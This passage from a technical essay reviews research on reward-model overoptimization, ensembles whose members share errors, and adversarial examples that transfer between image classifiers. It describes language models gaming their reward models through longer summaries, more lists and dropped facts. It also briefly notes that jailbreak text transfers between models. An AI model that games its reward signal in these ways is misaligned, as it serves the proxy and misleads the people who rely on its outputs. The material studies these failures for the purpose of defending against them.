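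Better labels can also introduce new candidate concepts. "Approved by an expert after a week" lies between "approved by a hurried reviewer" and "good", and it agrees with "good" on every answer whose faults an expert can find in a week. Labels from those experts can't separate it from "good", and a planner that pursues it has a reason to look for faults that take longer to find. Planted errors avoid this limit only if they resemble the errors the planner will later produce.

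## Reward models that share their errors

Engineers rarely optimize a language model against people's judgments directly, because people are slow and expensive. They usually train a reward model, a network that learns from human comparisons to score answers, and then optimize the language model against those scores. The reward model becomes the proxy, and optimization can exploit its mistakes. Engineers can also train several reward models for the same job to test whether agreement between them removes the mistakes.

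### Ten bad answers in a thousand

Suppose each of five reward models wrongly gives a high score to 5% of answers, and a search accepts an answer only if all five score it highly. If the models err independently, the chance that a given answer fools all five is

0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0000003

or about 3 in 10 million. A search through 1,000 candidates will almost never meet such an answer.

If the five models share a fifth of their errors, so that 1% of answers fool all of them, the same search would find about ten such answers. A single model would let through 50, so the panel helps, but adding 45 more models with the same shared errors would still leave ten. The expected number falls below one only if the models share less than 2% of their errors.

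As with the misleading answers that reviewers approved of, the harm depends on how highly the ten answers score.

### A stand-in for human judgement

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) was the first systematic measurement of how reward models fail as optimization pressure grows. Collecting enough human comparisons would have cost too much, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced the human judges. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer it scored higher as the better one. Gao and colleagues trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

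They used two optimization methods. Best-of-n selection has the language model write n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself.

Their measure of optimization pressure is the KL divergence between the optimized model and the original one, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). For best-of-n selection it is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

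Choosing the best of 1,000 answers gives 5.9 nats, or 8.5 bits. That is a little less than the 10 bits for keeping only answers in the top thousandth, because the best of 1,000 random answers falls outside the top thousandth more than a third of the time.

With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and with the original model's average score set to zero, two curves fitted the gold scores well:

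Best-of-n: R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (α − β × ln d)

The coefficient α measures how fast true reward rises at first, and β measures how strongly further optimization reduces it. Gao and colleagues connect these coefficients to the Goodhart effects that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished. The proxy score rises at a faster rate than α, and they interpret the difference as the regressional effect. They attribute β mostly to the extremal effect, because a simple regressional error would never make true reward fall.

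To illustrate the best-of-n curve with invented coefficients, let α be 1 and β be 0.2, and let the proxy score rise by 1.2 for each unit of d. The slope of the gold curve is α − 2βd, so it peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2.5, with a height of α²/(4β) = 1.25.

| Answers per question (n) | KL divergence (nats) | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.42 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 2.28 | 1.18 |
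| 1,400 (the peak) | 6.25 | 3.00 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.80 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 4.30 | 1.02 |

Ten answers per question give 72% of the greatest possible improvement. Beyond 1,400 answers, the proxy score keeps rising while the gold score slowly falls, and the gold score would return to zero at about 200 billion answers per question. The curve for reinforcement learning peaks where d = e^(α/β − 1).

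Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they lost less true reward under optimization. Training on more comparisons also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 scored hardly better than chance. KL divergence was a poor way to compare best-of-n with reinforcement learning, which used far more of it to reach the same result.

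One riddle from their data, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", shows a drop and recovery in the gold score that the averages hide. With ten candidates, the proxy's top answer was a sponge, which had a gold score of 0.48. With a hundred, it was a rambling sentence about a tornado, which had a high proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000, it was a pothole, which had a gold score of 0.55.

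The pothole shows that the gold model also makes mistakes. It has the same GPT-3 architecture as the proxies, and any error they share counts as a success in this design. The measured decline comes only from errors that the proxy makes and the gold model doesn't. Gao and colleagues list correlation between reward models as a reason the results might not carry over to real human preferences.

### Five copies and five strangers

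An ensemble combines the scores of several models into one. How much the models have in common depends on when their training diverged. A reward model normally begins as a language model pretrained on a huge body of ordinary text, and is then fine-tuned to score answers. Models that share pretraining start fine-tuning with identical weights, and therefore with the same internal representation of language. Models pretrained separately start from different random weights and are trained on different samples of text.

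Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used five members with the same pretraining and the same comparisons. Only the starting values of the final scoring layer and the order of the data varied. They tried three ways of combining the scores:

- the mean
- the lowest score
- the mean minus a penalty that grows with the members' disagreement

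With best-of-n selection from up to 12,500 answers, the ensembles' final gold scores were up to about 30% higher than the single-model average. When Coste and colleagues flipped a quarter of the labels to simulate disagreement between human raters, the gain rose to about 75%. The lowest score and the penalized mean showed no overoptimization. As with the thermometers, the plain mean doesn't limit the effect of one bad reading, and it still overoptimized on the noisy labels.

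Under reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules prevented overoptimization only when combined with a small penalty on KL divergence. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times larger, and performance suffered.

These are impressive gains for five near-copies, but the experiment leaves out an important kind of error, the systematic rater bias that every reward model would learn. As in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, a gold model both supplied the labels and judged the results, and some labels were flipped at random.

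Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained reward models on human comparisons and varied the pretraining. They pretrained five models from scratch at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each one five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for every task and size. The 25 models performed almost equally well on ordinary test data. At the largest size (3 billion parameters), their accuracy in predicting human preferences between summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

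Selection brought out the differences between reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues had one of the large models choose the best of 64 summaries and then scored the winner with the others. Selection raised the average score from 0.67 to 2.88 by the chooser's own scoring. Models with the same pretraining as the chooser gave the winners an average of 2.63, and models with separate pretraining gave them 2.35. About a tenth of the apparent improvement disappeared under scoring by models with the same pretraining, and about a quarter under scoring by models with separate pretraining. Much of what a search finds in a single reward model is therefore peculiar to that model, which is the best evidence here for the hope that agreement between models helps.

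The ensembles behaved accordingly. The table shows how often a larger reward model preferred the selected answer to an ordinary one from the original language model. Each ensemble took the plain mean of its members' scores.

| Task | One reward model | Five with shared pretraining | Five with separate pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts, best of 64 | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
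| Replies from an assistant, best of 32 | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

Separate pretraining removed about a third of the cases in which the selected summary failed to win. Reinforcement learning, which moves much further from the original model, widened some of the gaps. With medium-sized reward models and the weakest KL penalty, the summaries scored 1.43 with a single reward model, 1.56 with five that shared pretraining, and 2.04 with five pretrained separately. With the smallest reward models, however, even the separately pretrained ensemble did not prevent overoptimization, and the score fell from −0.37 to −0.82 when the penalty was reduced from 0.1 to 0.01.

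### Errors that every member had

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for ways in which the optimized models had drifted from the human data, and found several that ensembles did nothing to prevent:

- The share of assistant replies written as lists rose from roughly 8% in the human data to about 50%, both for three of the five members and for the ensemble.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and the longest stretch of text they had in common with the original post also doubled.
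- In a task that rewarded factual consistency, news summaries became shorter and dropped their numbers. A summary that asserts less has fewer chances to be wrong.

The length and copying can be traced to the labels, where human raters slightly preferred summaries that were longer or copied more. Optimization made these slight preferences dominant. The lists are harder to explain, because they were as common among the replies that raters rejected as among those they preferred. The bias toward lists might come from the web text that all five members were pretrained on, from their shared architecture, or from a pattern in the labels that a simple count of lists doesn't reveal.

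Averaging therefore reduces errors that come from one model's random starting point or from the particular sample of text it was trained on. Errors that come from the shared labels, body of text or architecture are present in every model, so they remain in the average.

Eisenstein and colleagues also give a reason why the members' scores don't diverge when they are wrong. Ensembles tend to disagree near the boundary between good and bad answers, where the data are ambiguous. A strong search moves answers far from the training data, where the members can all extrapolate the same way. When they do, a penalty for disagreement has no effect.

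Pretraining several models takes a lot of compute, and methods that save compute make the problem worse by giving the members more in common. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes one that puts three separate scoring layers on a single network, and reports that it greatly reduces overoptimization compared with a single reward model. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists others, such as averaging the weights of several reward models into one. Because of what the members share, such methods can help only with errors that arise late in training.

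### How many judges a panel is worth

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put the arithmetic of shared errors in a more general form. If J judges have errors of equal size with an average correlation of ρ, their mean is only as accurate as the mean of

J / (1 + (J − 1) × ρ)

independent judges. In a small test with real models, four judges were worth about 1.5. By the formula, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56, and at that correlation even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/ρ, or 1.8.

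Afrin and Shihab also bound the damage from a search. If errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ for each judge, the best of K candidates has a score that overstates its quality, on average, by at most

σ × √(2 ln K / the effective number of judges)

leaving aside any constant offset. For 1,000 candidates the limit is 3.7σ with one judge and 1.9σ with four independent ones. With four judges worth 1.5 it is 3.0σ, and no number of further judges with the same correlation can bring it below 2.8σ.

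The estimate of 1.5 may be too low because Afrin and Shihab measured quality with a separate judge's scores. They prove that random mistakes in such scores look exactly like an error shared by the whole panel.

They also prove that the panel's scores alone can't reveal a shared error. Suppose every judge scores long answers one point too high. If long answers really were one point better, the scores would be the same, and so would the disagreement between judges. Telling the two cases apart requires evidence from outside the panel, and good outside evidence is scarce. When Afrin and Shihab compared two external judges, the judges' scores had a correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended questions, which have no answer key.

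A more careful test used five judges, every possible subset of them and 32 candidate answers per mathematics problem. The full panel picked a correct answer about 10% of the time, nearly 3 percentage points more than the average single judge, and it overestimated the quality of its choices less. Unlike in the results of Coste and colleagues, none of the more elaborate combining rules clearly beat the plain mean at picking correct answers. The language model that wrote the answers was tiny and solved only 3% of the problems, so the test is weak evidence about larger systems.

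*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging reward models mitigates reward hacking when the models come from a single distribution, such as repeated training runs, and derives how fast the benefit grows. But the average of many runs converges to the training procedure's average result, so if every run overrates long answers, the average will too.

### Models from different companies

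Reward models from different organizations may not have much less in common than five models from one laboratory, judging by evidence on language models in general. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares hundreds of models and finds that when two models both get a question wrong, they often give the same wrong answer. In one case, two models from Google and Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Models with shared characteristics had more errors in common, as expected, but so did more accurate models. Mistakes in the answer keys could explain part of the link with accuracy, since good models tend to agree on a right answer that the key marks as wrong. If the rest is real, better models will be less independent judges.

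*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and suggests overlapping training data, similar feedback training and similar architectures as causes. These correlations don't by themselves show that the models make the same mistakes, because the paper defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome. Even two forecasters who always gave the correct probabilities would have correlated errors by this measure. If both correctly give an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, both are off by 0.7 in the same direction.

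### Results up to 2026

Later work supports the basic curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, and finds that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula fits these methods too, with half the error of a quadratic. A 2026 survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describes overoptimization as remarkably consistent across methods and model sizes, and warns that evaluators that reason better aren't necessarily more robust.

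Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the dependence on data that the earlier work could not pin down. In their model, the gain in true reward from optimizing can't exceed

σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is now the spread of true reward among answers, K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of human comparisons and p is the fraction of all answers relevant to a given question. More optimization pays only until K reaches roughly the logarithm of pM. Beyond that, the search has used up what the comparisons can tell it. Because the data enter through a logarithm, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by only about 40% when p is 1.

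The predicted shape accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The bound applies however the comparisons are used, so in this theoretical model it also limits an ensemble of any size that learns from the same comparisons. Extra members can extract the information in the comparisons more reliably but can't add to it. The theoretical model assumes that the quality of one answer reveals nothing about the quality of another. Real reward models generalize between answers and bring knowledge from pretraining, so the bound doesn't strictly apply to them.

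Collecting new comparisons is therefore a more promising remedy than adding ensemble members. Gao and colleagues calculated that collecting new labels and retraining the proxy k times over a run of reinforcement learning should raise the final reward by β × d × ln k, if the coefficients stay constant from round to round. Labeling the optimized model's own answers lets raters see the exaggerated lists and overlong summaries that were rare in the original data. Each further round adds less because the gain is logarithmic, and retraining doesn't correct errors in the raters' own judgement.

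The best reward models still share biases. *One Bias After Another* (2026) documents sycophancy, overconfidence, and sensitivity to the writing styles of particular model families. It reports successful fixes for some biases and traces many to developers' decisions. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting a single bias redirects the optimization pressure elsewhere. Similarly, if someone fixed the supply of one neglected good in the town with housing and clean water, the planner would draw on the others instead.

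### Length as a convergent feature

Reliance on length meets the definition of convergence, since all five separately pretrained reward models in the experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues pushed summaries to become much longer. Length is easy to compute and slightly correlated with what raters prefer, so nearly any learner will find it useful. The 2024 work on direct alignment found that weaker models extrapolated more strongly on simple features such as length. Simplicity may therefore make a feature both easy for every learner to find and easy to exploit, and there is a similar concern with image classifiers. Keeping only the features common to all five reward models would remove many idiosyncratic errors but keep the reliance on length.

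The models all detect summary length correctly, though, and the number of characters in a text is about as natural a quantity as any. Their error is in the readout, the rule that turns length into a score. That rule was roughly right over the narrow range of lengths in the human data, but the models extended it to summaries twice as long. Because all five learned from the same labels over the same range, they converged on the mistaken rule as well as the feature.

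In the direct-alignment experiments, correcting for length changed the trade-off between KL divergence and quality but did not eliminate overoptimization, and may have made it worse.

Defenders of natural abstractions could object that five models trained on one set of labels are hardly a wide range of learners. A model trained on different evidence about summaries, such as how well readers could answer questions about the original post, might not learn to reward extra length. A result from Eisenstein and colleagues supports this objection. They judged the outputs of reinforcement learning with both the larger reward model, which had learned from the same human comparisons, and PaLM 2, a language model that hadn't seen them. PaLM 2 detected more reward hacking, with win rates that fell as the KL divergence grew. A judge with different evidence exposed shared errors better than another judge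 with the same evidence and a different random seed.

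## Image classifiers that learn the same fragile features

The five reward models favoured overlong summaries, an error that anyone reading the summaries can see. Image classifiers also share errors, but many come from patterns too faint for people to notice.

An image classifier reads a photograph as a grid of numbers and computes a score for each class, such as "dog" or "cat". Given a photograph of a dog, an attacker who knows the network's weights can calculate how the "cat" score responds to a small change in each number, then nudge every number in the direction that raises the score. After a few rounds, the network classifies the photograph as a cat, though a person still sees a dog. Researchers call such an image an adversarial example. Adversarial examples are a Goodhart effect on a learned concept, in which the "cat" score is the proxy and the presence of a cat is the target.

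These attacks often transfer to other networks. The forum essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* explains why this is puzzling. If a network's errors were arbitrary bugs, different networks should have different ones, just as two hastily written programs rarely have the same bug. The hope that agreement between learners filters out errors also depends on different learners making different errors.

### A useful signal that a tiny change can reverse

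Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) gave the explanation that shaped the later debate in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argued that a classifier uses any signal that predicts the label, and that ears or a tail are no more natural to it than an equally predictive pattern that people can't see. Attacks work by reversing the patterns people can't see.

Their definitions cover the case of two classes, with the label y equal to +1 or −1. A feature f is any function from an image to a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. It is useful if it correlates with the label:

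E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ above zero

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst change δ that an attacker may make:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ above zero

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition and fails the second. "Fragile" is a convenient shorthand for it.

A feature can be both accurate and fragile. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, and each pixel is on average 0.02 brighter than normal in pictures of cats and 0.02 darker in pictures of dogs, with independent random noise of standard deviation 1. A single pixel is almost useless for telling cats from dogs. But the sum of all the pixels averages 200 above normal for cats and 200 below for dogs, with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the right class 97.7% of the time. If an attacker darkens every pixel of a cat picture by 0.04, which is far less than the noise, the average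 sum falls from 200 above normal to 200 below, and the sign is right only 2.3% of the time.

This feature has 10,000 channels with independent noise, and that redundancy would protect it well against an attacker who could corrupt only a few of them. The attacker here can change every channel, but only slightly. Replacing the sum with the median, which protected the tank's thermometers, wouldn't help, because the attack also lowers the median by 0.04. Whether redundancy helps therefore depends on whether the attacker is limited in how many channels they can corrupt or in how much they can change each one.

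### Learning to classify from wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues needed to show that real datasets contain such features. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and built a new training set from it in which every label looks wrong to a person:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on the original photographs.
2. For each training photograph they chose a target class. In one version of the set the choice was random. In another it followed a fixed rule, so that, for example, all dogs got the target "cat".
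3. They changed the photograph very slightly, until the classifier gave it the target class.
4. They stored the changed photograph with the target class as its label. A picture that plainly shows a dog now had the label "cat".
5. They trained a new classifier from scratch on these pictures alone, and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

They repeated the procedure on a simplified version of ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs. The table gives the share of ordinary test photographs that each classifier got right.

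| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed photographs, random target classes | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed photographs, target classes from a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 gives 10% accuracy. The fixed-rule result is more informative than the other, although it is lower. A classifier that relied on visible shapes would have learned to label dog shapes as cats, and would then get ordinary dogs wrong. The faint pattern that the attack added is the only cue in the training set that leads to the right answer on ordinary photographs, so the new classifier must have learned this pattern and found it in unaltered photographs of cats. The pattern is therefore a real regularity in cat pictures, and the first classifier was right to treat it as evidence.

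This also explains why attacks transfer between networks. If the fragile patterns belong to the data, networks trained separately on similar data will tend to learn them, and one attack will work on many networks. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five network designs on the fixed-rule set made with a sixth network. The sixth network's attacks most often fooled the designs that had learned most from the set.

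Five network designs learned the same invisible pattern, which is the kind of convergence that matters for natural abstractions. The pattern is also predictive, yet an attacker can reverse it with a change nobody notices. So a concept may not survive optimization even if different networks learn it and it predicts well on ordinary data.

### Objections from 2019 and later

The online journal Distill invited other researchers to respond. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports no failed replications, and adds that two of the researchers who repeated the main experiment had been sceptical beforehand. The objections concern how to interpret the experiment.

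Goh (2019, *Robust Feature Leakage*) pointed out that an attack towards a random class may also add a faint trace of that class's visible features, such as a slight blue tint for "aeroplane". A learner could use that trace to classify ordinary photographs. Goh trained a linear classifier on ten provably robust features alone. With the random-target set, it reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary photographs, so robust features explain part of that result. With the fixed-rule set, it reached 6.8%, which is below chance, so the leak can't explain the fixed-rule result. Goh concluded that fragile features plausibly explain most of the fixed-rule result.

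*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that the tiny perturbations aren't necessary. Wallace trained a network briefly, collected the 18,768 training photographs that it got wrong, and labelled them with its wrong answers. A new network trained only on these unaltered, mislabelled photographs classified 49.7% of ordinary photographs correctly. On his account, the wrong labels carry information about the first network, which the second network recovers. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied for the original team that this is the same phenomenon. If the first network calls a horse on grass a frog because frogs often appear against green, the second learns that green suggests frogs, which is often true.

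The objection in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) bears most directly on whether agreement between models helps. Nakkiran searched for changes to an image that would fool one network while ten others, trained from different random starts, still classified it correctly. He then tested these changes on a newly trained network not used in the search. The table shows how often each attack produced the intended wrong class, for two ways of limiting the size of the change.

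| Attack | Network attacked | New network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, limit on each pixel | 99.6% | 52.1% |
| Nakkiran's, limit on each pixel | 98.6% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary, limit on the total change | 99.9% | 82.5% |
| Nakkiran's, limit on the total change | 99.3% | 1.7% |

Nakkiran also repeated the mislabelling experiment with his images, and a new network trained on them classified under 3% of ordinary photographs correctly. The images exploit errors in one network's weights that don't correspond to any pattern in the data. He concluded that attacks find either fragile features or mere bugs, depending on how the attacker searches, and that both are abundant. Engstrom and colleagues accepted this, saying they had never meant that all adversarial examples come from features. They took the images' failure to transfer as further evidence that attacks transfer because of shared features.

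This is the most encouraging result in the exchange for an engineer deciding whether to require agreement between networks. A single extra network would catch nearly all of Nakkiran's images, but it would miss between half and four-fifths of ordinary adversarial images, even though the attacker wasn't trying to fool it. An attacker who needs several networks to agree would have reason to avoid the bugs and use the features the networks share.

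Nakkiran's own run of the fixed-rule experiment also shows that the new network doesn't always learn the invisible pattern over the visible shapes. When the change to each pixel was limited, 23.7% of the network's answers on ordinary photographs were correct, while 40.4% followed the scrambled rule it could learn from the visible shapes. When the total change was limited instead, 33.2% were correct and 27.3% followed the scrambled rule.

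Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) raised a different doubt in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, about how widely learners share fragile features. All of Ilyas's networks learned from labels. Li, Wang and colleagues built training sets that contained only the robust or only the fragile features of such a network, then trained new networks on them in four ways. One used labels. The other three were self-supervised, meaning the network learns from the images alone, for example by filling in hidden patches or removing added noise. They measured how well a simple classifier could use what each network had learned, as a share of what the same method achieves on normal photographs.

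On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the network that learned from labels reached 64.5% of normal performance with fragile features, while the one that learned by removing noise reached only 14.1%. With robust features, they reached 88.0% and 86.1%. Attacks also hardly transferred between training methods. Li and colleagues conclude that fragile features are shortcuts that suit one way of learning.

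This partly supports the hope in natural abstractions, because widening the range of learners removes many fragile features. But Li and colleagues extracted the fragile features from a label-trained network, so the test favoured learners of that type, and self-supervised networks may have fragile features of their own. Li and colleagues also found that the robust features weren't very robust. Ilyas and colleagues had reported that ordinary training on the robust-only set gives a classifier with real resistance to attack, but most of that resistance disappeared under stronger attacks and other training methods.

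Later work distinguishes between kinds of fragile features. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) separates small patterns entangled with visible features, such as the fine detail that accompanies an ear, from accidental patterns that come from how the dataset was assembled. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps Nakkiran's distinction and uses "adversarial bugs" only for blind spots specific to one set of weights.

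### Features that share directions

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) gives a second explanation of why attacks transfer, based on how networks store features. Each layer of a network holds a list of numbers, called its activations, and a common hypothesis is that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of those lists. A layer with 500 activations has room for only 500 directions at right angles to each other, but the network may need many more features. In superposition, a layer holds more features than it has activations, so some of their directions overlap, but the network can still recover each feature approximately.

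The cost is interference. If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, reading feature j gives

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over the other features i

On ordinary inputs, few features are active at once and the second term stays small. An attacker can activate combinations of features that ordinary inputs never contain.

For example, a small invented network, A, stores four features in two dimensions, with "cat" pointing right, "truck" left, "dog" up and "ship" down. Its cat score is therefore the cat evidence minus the truck evidence, and its dog score is the dog evidence minus the ship evidence. Network B stores the same features but puts "cat" opposite "ship" and "dog" opposite "truck". For both networks, the correct answer is whichever of the four has the most evidence.

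| | Cat | Dog | Truck | Ship | Network A: cat score, dog score | Network B: cat score, dog score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original evidence | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90, 0.70 | 0.90, 0.70 |
| After the attack | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.78, 0.82 | 0.90, 0.70 |

The attack changes each amount of evidence by 0.06. Cat still has the most evidence, so it is still the right answer, but network A now answers "dog" because the added truck evidence counts against cat and the missing ship evidence counts for dog. If each feature had its own direction, the attacker would have had to change the cat and dog evidence by more than 0.10 each, and the right answer would then have been "dog". Network B isn't fooled, because the same truck and ship changes cancel the attack.

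Stevinson and colleagues prove the general rule. The best attack from class j to class k changes the evidence for each class i in proportion to

vᵢ · (vₖ − vⱼ)

The second proposition concerns two networks whose directions differ by a rotation or reflection Q. Applying Q to every direction leaves all the dot products unchanged, because (Qvᵢ) · (Qvₖ − Qvⱼ) = vᵢ · (vₖ − vⱼ), so the networks have the same best attacks on the input, even though their activations may look completely different.

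They tested this on small networks that had to name the class with the most evidence, as in the example. When a network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. Networks with fewer dimensions than classes learned overlapping directions, and the arrangement depended on which kinds of evidence often occurred together in the training data. The table shows how often an attack on one network worked on another that differed only in its random start, with the standard deviation over 45 pairs.

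| Training data | Arrangement of the directions | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for different classes is unrelated | Differs from network to network | 5% (± 5) |
| Classes come in pairs whose evidence occurs together | Partly fixed | 33% (± 18) |
| Classes form a ring, and neighbours' evidence often occurs together | Nearly identical, apart from rotation | 98% (± 11) |

This is a problem for the idea that natural concepts are safe. Structure in the world is supposed to be why different learners arrive at the same concepts. Here, more structure in the data did make the networks more alike, and because they were more alike, an attack on one worked on nearly all of them.

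The transfer rates come from these toy networks. For real photographs, Stevinson and colleagues tested whether attacks follow the pattern that the overlaps predict. When they limited an image classifier's last layer to two dimensions for ten classes, the overlaps predicted well how an attack would affect the classes it wasn't aimed at (a correlation of 0.89). With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16. The classifiers with more dimensions are still open to attack, so superposition can't be the whole explanation, and they claim only that it is sufficient to cause vulnerability.

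The evidence from larger networks is less clear. *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (Klause and Bunzel, 2025) used a common measure of how similarly two networks represent the same images to compare 20 standard image classifiers. It found no consistent link between that similarity and how often attacks transferred. But most of the attacks transferred around 90% of the time between nearly all pairs, which left little variation to explain. The similarity measure also averages over many layers, while the proposition concerns the directions that separate the classes. So this is weak evidence against the account.

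### Changing the picture or changing the activations

An attack can also change a network's activations directly instead of changing the image. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) argues that whether an attack transfers depends on which of the two it changes.

Their proof uses two networks that compute exactly the same function. The first turns an image x into activations φ(x) and scores them with weights w. The second uses activations Q⁻¹φ(x) and weights Qᵀw, where Q is any invertible matrix, and the two changes cancel. An attack on the image affects both networks equally, because they give the same output for every image. An attack that adds a vector δ to the activations raises the first network's score by w · δ and the second's by w · Qδ, and for a typical Q these are unrelated. If Q is a random rotation, the second effect is as likely to be negative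 as positive, and its average size relative to the first is about

√(2 / (πH))

where H is the number of activations. For H = 512, that is 3.5%.

Gupta and colleagues then trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starts. They optimized a single change that would make a network classify 20 photographs of one class as another. Changes to the pixels worked almost as well on networks they hadn't attacked. Changes to a hidden layer worked on the attacked networks but mostly failed on the others. Changes to the first layer transferred somewhat, perhaps because the networks had not yet diverged much there. Attacking up to seven networks at once didn't make the hidden-layer changes transfer better. The researchers found the same contrast in language models, where ordinary text that defeats a model's safety training can transfer, but sequences of optimized vectors fed straight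 into the model mostly don't.

A planner that moves objects around in the world is attacking the network's input. A second network trained in the same way is likely to share the errors the planner finds, so it is a poor check on them. A planner might instead search over activations, for example when it imagines future states inside its own model of the world. Errors found that way will usually not transfer to a second network.

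It would be wrong to conclude that the second network doesn't have those errors. In the proof, anyone who knows Q can translate the attack into Q⁻¹δ, and its effect on the second network is then

(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹δ) = w · δ

which is exactly the effect it had on the first. The attack failed to transfer because the two networks use different coordinates, and a translation between them carries over the errors along with the concepts, as it would for Alice and Bob. An engineer would therefore get a better check by turning the planner's imagined state into something both networks can look at, such as a picture of the expected result, and asking the second network about that. An activation pattern that no real scene could produce will probably not survive the conversion.

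### People are slightly sensitive too

Human vision differs from a neural network more than two networks differ from each other, so testing people is a harder test of how widely these features are shared. Elsayed and colleagues (2018) made adversarial images that transferred strongly between computer vision models and flashed them to people for less than a tenth of a second. The changes biased people's answers towards the class the attack had targeted. Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) removed the time pressure. They showed people two altered copies of one photograph and asked, for instance, which was more like a cat, when neither looked like one. People picked the copy altered towards "cat" more often than chance (50%), even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 on a scale of 0 to 255.

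In people, the effect is only a slight bias when they have to pick between options. In Nakkiran's experiment, changing each pixel by up to 8 steps made a network give the attacker's chosen answer 99.6% of the time. Still, the bias in people is hard to explain if the patterns are only accidents of network training. Veerabadran and colleagues attribute it to statistical regularities of natural images that both people and networks pick up. A commenter on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* concluded from such work that if people aren't fully robust either, their labels for the strange cases a search turns up may not be reliable.

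These results fit the view that at least some fragile features are real features of the world that people give very little weight. If so, a person and an easily fooled network may differ less in which features they have than in the readout that combines them.

### Analysis: do fragile features meet the natural-latent conditions?

None of these experiments measured mediation or redundancy, so we can only infer the answer, and it depends on what we count as the parts.

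Suppose the parts are blocks of pixels within one photograph, as in the earlier invented picture with 10,000 faintly tinted pixels. The pixels are independent given the class, so the class satisfies mediation exactly. Either half of the picture reveals the class with 92% accuracy. With ten times as many pixels, either half would be wrong only about four times in a million, which is redundancy by any reasonable standard. An attacker could still reverse the answer by changing each pixel by 0.04. The natural-latent conditions identify the variable the parts share, which here is the class. They don't distinguish a readout that uses the ears from one that uses the tint, because both give the same value on ordinary pictures.

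Real fragile features are less accurate than this one, and an inaccurate feature fails as a natural latent. Suppose the only classes are cats and dogs, equally common, and that the ears and the tail each reveal the class exactly, while a faint pattern agrees with it 80% of the time. Given the pattern, the ears and tail still share 0.72 bits of information, so the pattern fails mediation. It also fails redundancy, since an observer who sees only the ears is left with 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the pattern.

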